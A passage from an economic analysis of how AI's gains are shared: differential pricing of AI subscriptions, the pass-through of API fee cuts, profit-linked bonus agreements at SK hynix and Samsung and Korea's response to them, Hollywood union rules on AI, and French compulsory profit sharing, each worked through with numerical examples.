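Suppose that a rich country and a poor one each have 1,000 potential subscribers, and that each subscriber costs $10 to serve. The most that people will pay ranges evenly from $0 to $100 in the rich country and from $0 to $40 in the poor one. A monopolist that must charge the same price in both countries makes the most profit at $55, which nobody in the poor country will pay. If it can set a separate price for the poor country, it charges $25 there and gains 375 subscribers and $5,625 in profit. The rich country's price stays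 at $55, so everyone is at least as well off.

Charging less in poor countries works only if people in rich countries cannot buy the cheaper subscriptions. The ban on reselling usually favours the provider, but it also makes these lower prices possible. A law that required one price for everyone could leave poor countries without service.

These discounts do not reach people who cannot pay even the cost of service, and the developer can withdraw them at any time. A public subsidy could fill the gap. The American Lifeline programme takes up to $9.25 a month off phone or internet service for most eligible low-income households, and telephone companies fund it through a charge they usually add to customers' bills. It does not cover AI subscriptions. If it did, and the funding worked the same way, other subscribers would probably bear most of the cost. A subsidy from general taxes would draw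 on a wider group, including shareholders.

### Who gains when the API price falls

The outcome of an access rule aimed at businesses depends on what a business does with its savings. Suppose a software company offers a writing assistant to 1,000 people, whose willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. For each subscriber, the company pays a developer $30 in API fees and has $10 of other costs. Running the model costs the developer $15, so the developer keeps half of the fee, which is at the low end of Barclays' estimates. A new rule then cuts the fee to $20.

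If the software company has no competitors, its most profitable price is halfway between its cost per subscriber and $100. When that cost falls by $10, the price falls from $70 to $65, so the company passes on half of the saving. If many companies sell equally good assistants, the price equals the cost and falls by the full $10.

| Monthly effect of the cut | One software company | Many competing companies |
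|---|---|---|
| Price of the assistant | $70 to $65 | $40 to $30 |
| Number of subscribers | 300 to 350 | 600 to 700 |
| Software shareholders | Gain $3,250 | No change |
| Subscribers | Gain $1,625 | Gain $6,500 |
| Developer's profit before training costs | Falls by $2,750 | Falls by $5,500 |

If there is only one software company, its shareholders get two-thirds of the gain and its subscribers get one-third. The rule then mostly moves profit from the developer's owners to the software company's owners, who may be at least as rich. If there are many companies, subscribers get the whole gain. In both cases the total gain exceeds the developer's loss, because more people can afford the assistant. But if the developer needed that profit to pay for training, subscribers might later have to use an older model.

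A cut in API fees is more likely to reach the public than a cut in the price per seat, because API fees rise with each customer served. In 2026 OpenAI cut the price of ChatGPT Business from $25 to $20 a seat per month on annual plans, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI Cuts ChatGPT Business Annual Price to $20 Per Seat*. If the software company buys 100 seats for its office staff, it saves $500 a month. Its cost of serving one more subscriber does not change, so if it had no competitors, it would leave its price at $70 and keep the whole $500.

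Giving a discount to one favoured company can be worse than having no rule on prices. Suppose many companies sell the assistant at $40, and the developer cuts the API fee to $20 for only one of them. That company can charge just under $40, take nearly all 600 subscribers and make a profit of about $6,000 a month, while the subscribers save almost nothing. If the developer had to offer the same fee to every company, competition would bring the price down to $30. More of a price cut could therefore reach the public if the developer had a duty to treat customers equally, but the developer might respond by offering no discount to anyone.

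## Labour agreements that share AI gains with workers

An employer that uses AI to spend less on staff keeps the savings unless someone can make it share them. Employees can bargain for part of the profit, as chip workers in South Korea have done, or for rules on how the employer uses AI and a payment when it does, as American film and television unions have done.

### Ten per cent of SK hynix's profit

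SK hynix makes memory chips for AI data centres. It has put 10% of its operating profit into staff bonuses since 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily, but a cap limited each bonus to half of the employee's annual salary. In September 2025 the company and its unions removed the cap and agreed to keep the 10% rule for ten years. Employees receive 80% of each bonus in the first year and 10% in each of the next two, according to the newspaper's article *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th*.

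SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 47.2 trillion won for 2025. With about 33,000 eligible employees, the average bonus comes to

0.10 × 47.2 trillion won ÷ 33,000 = 143 million won,

or about $98,000. Fortune (2026) put the average at $95,000. Under the deferral rule, about 114 million won is due in the first year and 14 million in each of the next two. An employee with a salary of 100 million won was awarded 148 million, according to The Investor, when the old cap would have allowed only 50 million.

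The next bonus could be five times as large. SK hynix expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won ($179 billion) in 2026, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). Ten per cent of that, divided among 35,000 employees, is about 714 million won ($510,000) each. The pool would be about $18 billion, roughly 30 times what SK hynix would owe on the same profit under the 2020 windfall formula.

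Customers probably pay little of the bonus pool, because the price that maximises SK hynix's profit also maximises 90% of that profit, so the company has no reason to charge more. Shareholders bear most of the cost. They received 2.1 trillion won in dividends for 2025, less than half of the bonus pool. The agreement also makes investment less attractive, since a new factory that would return 20% before tax returns 18% after employees receive their 10% of the profit.

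The bonuses may help SK hynix keep and recruit workers. Only 0.5% of its employees in South Korea left voluntarily in 2025, and the company hired 3.4 times as many people as in 2024, according to Financial News (2026). However, the agreement covered only the last few months of 2025, and people rarely leave a company during a boom.

### A ten-year promise reopened after one year

In the summer of 2026, SK hynix asked to pay up to 70% of the bonuses in its own shares. The unions objected that this broke the previous year's agreement and exposed employees to falls in the share price. The price fell from a peak of 2.919 million won on June 22 to 1.5 million in mid-August, so shares worth 350 million won at the peak would have fallen to 180 million.

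The unions threatened collective action, and the company lowered its demand to 60%. Production workers rejected that version by 25 votes (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*). In September they accepted an even split between cash and shares, with 57% in favour (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). The scheme is still due to run until 2034.

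The employees therefore lost the promise of cash but kept the 10%. They could threaten to stop production, which put them in a much stronger position than a windfall clause's distributor, who could only go to court. Some employees wanted to hold out for cash and founded a new union in August. Its membership fell from about 3,500 that month to 2,983 by late November, according to *SK하이닉스 통합노조, 과반 목표 '흔들'···임협 이후 이탈 가속* (강, 2026).

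The September agreement also lets SK hynix defer up to 3% of wages in a year when it makes a loss. According to Edaily, the two sides must first agree on crisis measures, including ones to protect jobs. Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, called such deals almost "a free option for the workers", because they collect bonuses in a boom and Korean law makes it hard to dismiss them in a downturn. This is broadly right about basic pay, but employees lose the bonus when profits disappear.

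### Samsung and the companies that followed

Employees at Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's larger rival, wanted the same bonuses. Membership of Samsung's main union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union asked for 15% of operating profit and threatened to strike from May 21. Its leader had said an 18-day strike would cost the company 18 trillion won.

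The two sides settled on May 20. Samsung promised its chip division 10.5% of the division's results in shares each year until 2035, with no cap but subject to certain conditions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* that the agreement covered about 78,000 employees, who could expect roughly $370,000 each in 2026.

Samsung divides 40% of the pool equally among the chip division's staff and the rest according to each unit's performance. If the division earns 300 trillion won, as Financial News (2026) assumed, the pool would be 31.5 trillion won. The equal part alone would give each employee about 160 million won, even in a unit that loses money. Employees who make phones, televisions and appliances were promised Samsung shares worth 6 million won.

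Those employees protested, and one of their unions demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each of them (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). They have a reasonable argument. At a parliamentary hearing in October, a lawmaker pointed out that the chip division had lost about 15 trillion won in 2023, and suggested that profits from the consumer division had helped pay for its investment and staff (권 (2026), *[2026 국감] 최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐*).

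The deal also divided the unions. The largest reportedly lost its majority status as members left (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). On December 3, members of another union voted to reject the chip bonus and demand new talks, although its negotiators had signed the agreement. Samsung refused, according to *삼성전자, 전삼노 성과급 재협상 요구 거부…"기존 합의 유효* (박, 2026).

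Unions elsewhere made similar demands, including at companies that had gained little from AI. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reported that Hyundai Motor's assembly workers held a three-day partial strike in July, seeking up to 30% of profit. Thousands of employees at Kakao, a messaging company, went on strike for the first time and asked for up to 15%. Hyundai had no windfall like SK hynix's, since its profit had fallen in 2025.

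### The workers outside the agreement

Many people who work in SK hynix's factories are employed by subcontractors and have no claim on the bonus pool. Some of them protested outside its Cheongju plant in the spring of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Labor unrest threatens to drag on Korea's manufacturing growth momentum*, 2026). A law that took effect that March lets unions of subcontracted workers bargain with the main company, so they can seek a share of the bonuses. Samsung's union leader told parliament only that the union would consider subcontractors' contribution in the 2027 talks.

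Permanent employees have a financial reason to delay sharing bonuses with subcontracted workers. If SK hynix's 25 trillion won bonus pool also had to cover 10,000 subcontracted workers on equal terms, the average bonus would fall from 714 million won to 556 million. The company could avoid this by enlarging the pool, but its shareholders would pay for the increase.

Most Korean workers are even less likely to get such an agreement. In businesses with fewer than 30 employees, only 0.1% of workers belong to a union, according to Financial News (2026). If SK hynix's pool were divided equally among all Koreans, each person would receive about $340. Instead, the agreement gives very large sums to a small group whose skills the AI boom has made more valuable, and nothing to people who may lose work to AI.

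### Whether employees may strike for a share of profit

In September 2026 South Korea's labour ministry tried to limit demands for bonuses fixed as a percentage of profit. Its new guidelines allow employers to bargain over these bonuses but do not require them to (The Korea Times, *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining*, 2026). The ministry argued that such demands can infringe shareholders' rights and restrict business decisions too much. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, said that a strike over Samsung's bonus would have been illegal under these guidelines (박, *김영훈 "삼성전자 '영업익 N% 성과급' 요구, 쟁의 땐 불법*, 2026).

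The guidelines do not cancel existing agreements, so SK hynix and Samsung still owe the bonuses. But their unions may be unable to strike for an extension when the schemes end, and unions at other companies may be unable to win similar schemes. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions replied that a ministry's guidelines cannot limit constitutional rights, so the courts may have to decide.

Kim also complained that the unions were taking their share of profit before the company had paid tax. This objection is weak because employees pay income tax on their bonuses, and South Korea's top income tax rates are higher than its corporate tax rate. The treasury may well collect more from a very large bonus than from the same amount of profit.

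Shareholders have a stronger complaint, because nobody consulted them. Some have sued SK hynix's chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to operating profit need shareholder approval. Nam (2026) reported in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz* that the government was considering a law to require this approval. Such a law would let shareholders veto bonuses that they pay for.

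### Hollywood's rules on the use of AI

An employer can still replace workers who receive a share of its profits. At Hyundai and its affiliate Kia, unions have asked for job guarantees before the companies bring in the humanoid robot Atlas. The Korean guidelines also bar employees from striking over a decision to adopt AI, but allow them to bargain once it leads to a concrete plan for job cuts, according to 박 (2026), in *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만"[종합]*.

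American screenwriters and actors won detailed rules on AI after long strikes in 2023. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, worried mainly about credit and fees. A studio could have generated a script with AI, called it the original and hired a writer to revise it. If an original script costs $100,000 and a rewrite $30,000, the studio would save $70,000 even if the writer had to redo nearly everything.

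The writers' 2023 agreement said that AI output did not count as literary or source material, so a writer who worked from an AI draft kept the fee and credit of a first writer. Studios had to disclose any AI material they gave writers, and could not require writers to use AI. The agreement also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, which made it harder to replace most of a team with software.

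SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, focused on digital replicas, computer-generated versions of real performers. Under its 2023 agreement, a producer that made a replica with an actor's help had to get the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of how it would be used, and pay the actor for the days they would have worked in person. At $1,200 a day, close to the union minimum at the time, the producer owed the actor $3,600 for a replica that replaced three days of filming. The producer still had to pay the actor's basic wage but could save on sets and crew.

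A producer that made a replica from old footage instead needed consent but could negotiate any fee, so a famous actor may do well and an unknown one may accept very little. The rules were weakest for synthetic performers, which do not resemble any particular person. A producer had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but the agreement set no fee.

Neither agreement required companies to pay members for training AI on their work. The Writers Guild reserved the right to argue that such training was forbidden. Studios usually own the scripts and films they commission, so any licence fee would go to the studio unless a union had negotiated a share.

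### Enforcement and the price of replacement

When one performer consents to an AI replica, other performers can still lose work. In 2025 the video game *Fortnite* used AI to reproduce the voice of the late James Earl Jones as Darth Vader, with his family's agreement. The family could not consent on behalf of actors who imitate Jones's voice for a living, and SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the American labour board, arguing that the company had failed to bargain with the union before replacing work its members could have done.

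Video game performers won AI protections in 2025 after a strike that began in July 2024. Their contract lets them suspend consent during a strike for new material made with their digital replicas. Without that right, an employer could keep using striking actors' voices, and the strike would put much less pressure on it.

The 2023 film and television contracts expired in May and June 2026, so both unions had to bargain over AI again after three years. A short contract lets a union respond to new technology, but it also gives employers an early chance to remove a protection. The SK hynix dispute suggests that a longer contract might not prevent this.

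Unions have sometimes accepted technology that replaces their members' work in return for payment. In 1942 American musicians stopped making records because recordings were replacing live bands. By 1944 the major record companies had agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free concerts. In 1960 dockworkers on the Pacific coast let employers bring in new machinery in return for about $5 million a year, which paid for earlier retirement and guaranteed earnings.

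A fee like this does not have to stop useful automation. Suppose that replacing a call-centre worker with AI saves the employer $30,000 a year, and that an agreement requires the employer to pay the worker $20,000 once. The employer still saves $10,000 in the first year and $30,000 in each later year. The worker receives some of the gain, though losing a career may cost them far more than $20,000.

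### Bargaining power after automation

A strike works by costing the employer money. Suppose an 18-day strike by chip workers would cost Samsung 18 trillion won. If machines could keep 90% of production going, the cost would fall to 1.8 trillion won, and the company would have much less reason to offer a large bonus.

The threat of automation can weaken workers' bargaining power even before their jobs are automated. The economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu built a model of the American economy in which firms can automate a job instead of filling it. Workers in the model know this and accept lower pay, so wages rise more slowly in good times. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data but did not observe individual negotiations, so their work is better evidence of how the effect could occur than of its size.

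The Korean chip makers are a partial counter-example. Their factories are already highly automated, and this has made the remaining workers more powerful. SK hynix's forecast profit comes to about 7 billion won ($5 million) per employee, so a small group can put a lot of money at risk by stopping work. Automation weakens workers it can replace but strengthens those who are still needed, so a chip engineer may gain bargaining power from the same technology that takes it from a translator.

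Unions can also protect existing members at the expense of people who have not yet been hired. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied the spread of industrial robots in Germany and found that manufacturing workers mostly kept jobs with their employers, often doing different tasks, while companies cut back by hiring fewer young people. An agreement that forbids layoffs could have the same result with AI, because young people who are never hired have no union to represent them.

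### Bargaining for a whole industry

Only about a tenth of American workers belong to a union. Sector-wide bargaining would cover more workers, because one agreement would set terms for every employer in an industry. In France, only about one in ten employees is a union member, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees because the government extends the agreements to companies that did not sign them.

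This would also make an automation fee easier to sustain. If only one call-centre company has to pay $20,000 for each worker it replaces, its rivals can undercut it. A fee that all of them have to pay gives none an advantage, unless the work moves abroad. Work done by software is easier to move abroad than work at a port, so the dockworkers' method may be harder to apply to office work.

Sector-wide bargaining depends on political support. New Zealand passed a law for it in 2022, and a new government repealed the law the next year, before any industry had completed an agreement.

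### Compulsory profit sharing in France

A state can also require profit sharing where there is no union. French companies with at least 50 employees must share profits above a normal return. If *B* is profit after tax, *C* is the owners' capital, *S* is wages and *V* is value added (roughly, sales minus purchases from other firms), the standard formula sets the pool at

½ × (*B* − 0.05*C*) × *S*/*V*.

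Employees receive half of any profit above a 5% return on capital, multiplied by labour's share of the company's value added.

In 1990, France lowered the threshold for compulsory profit sharing from 100 employees to 50. The economists Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar compared newly affected companies with others and found that the requirement raised workers' share of value added by 1.8 percentage points and reduced the profit share by 1.4 points. Lower-skilled employees earned more in total, while the pay of higher-skilled employees did not change. They found no effect on investment or productivity. Before the reform, an unusual number of companies had stayed just below 100 employees, which suggests that some owners disliked the obligation.

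These results are encouraging because employers did not recover the cost by cutting the wages of lower-skilled staff. The results also cast doubt on the hope that profit sharing pays for itself by making people work harder. But the newly affected companies were small and mostly earned ordinary profits, so a scheme that took much more from an AI company might affect investment differently.

The French formula also has a weakness if AI replaces workers. The table shows a hypothetical company with €400 million of capital that automates four-fifths of its jobs. Its output stays the same, the AI costs nothing, and the company pays 25% tax. The last two rows apply a 10% rule like SK hynix's to profit before tax.

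| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,000 | 600 |
| Wages | €150 million | €30 million |
| Value added | €300 million | €300 million |
| Profit before tax | €133 million | €253 million |
| Profit after tax | €100 million | €190 million |
| French pool | €20 million | €8.5 million |
| French pool, per employee | €6,667 | €14,167 |
| 10% of profit before tax | €13.3 million | €25.3 million |
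| 10% rule, per employee | €4,444 | €42,222 |

Profit nearly doubles, yet the French pool falls by more than half because wages are a much smaller share of value added. The 10% pool grows with profit, but it goes to only 600 people. The 2,400 people who lost their jobs receive nothing under either rule.

Mexico requires companies to share 10% of taxable profit, which avoids the problem with the French formula. But since 2021 it has limited each worker's payment to three months' pay or the average of the last three years' payments, whichever is higher. France also caps individual payments, at about €36,000 a year. Caps like these would have blocked most of SK hynix's expected 2026 bonus. The money above the cap could go to subcontractors' staff or people displaced by automation, but a law would have to require this, and the arrangement would then work much like a tax.
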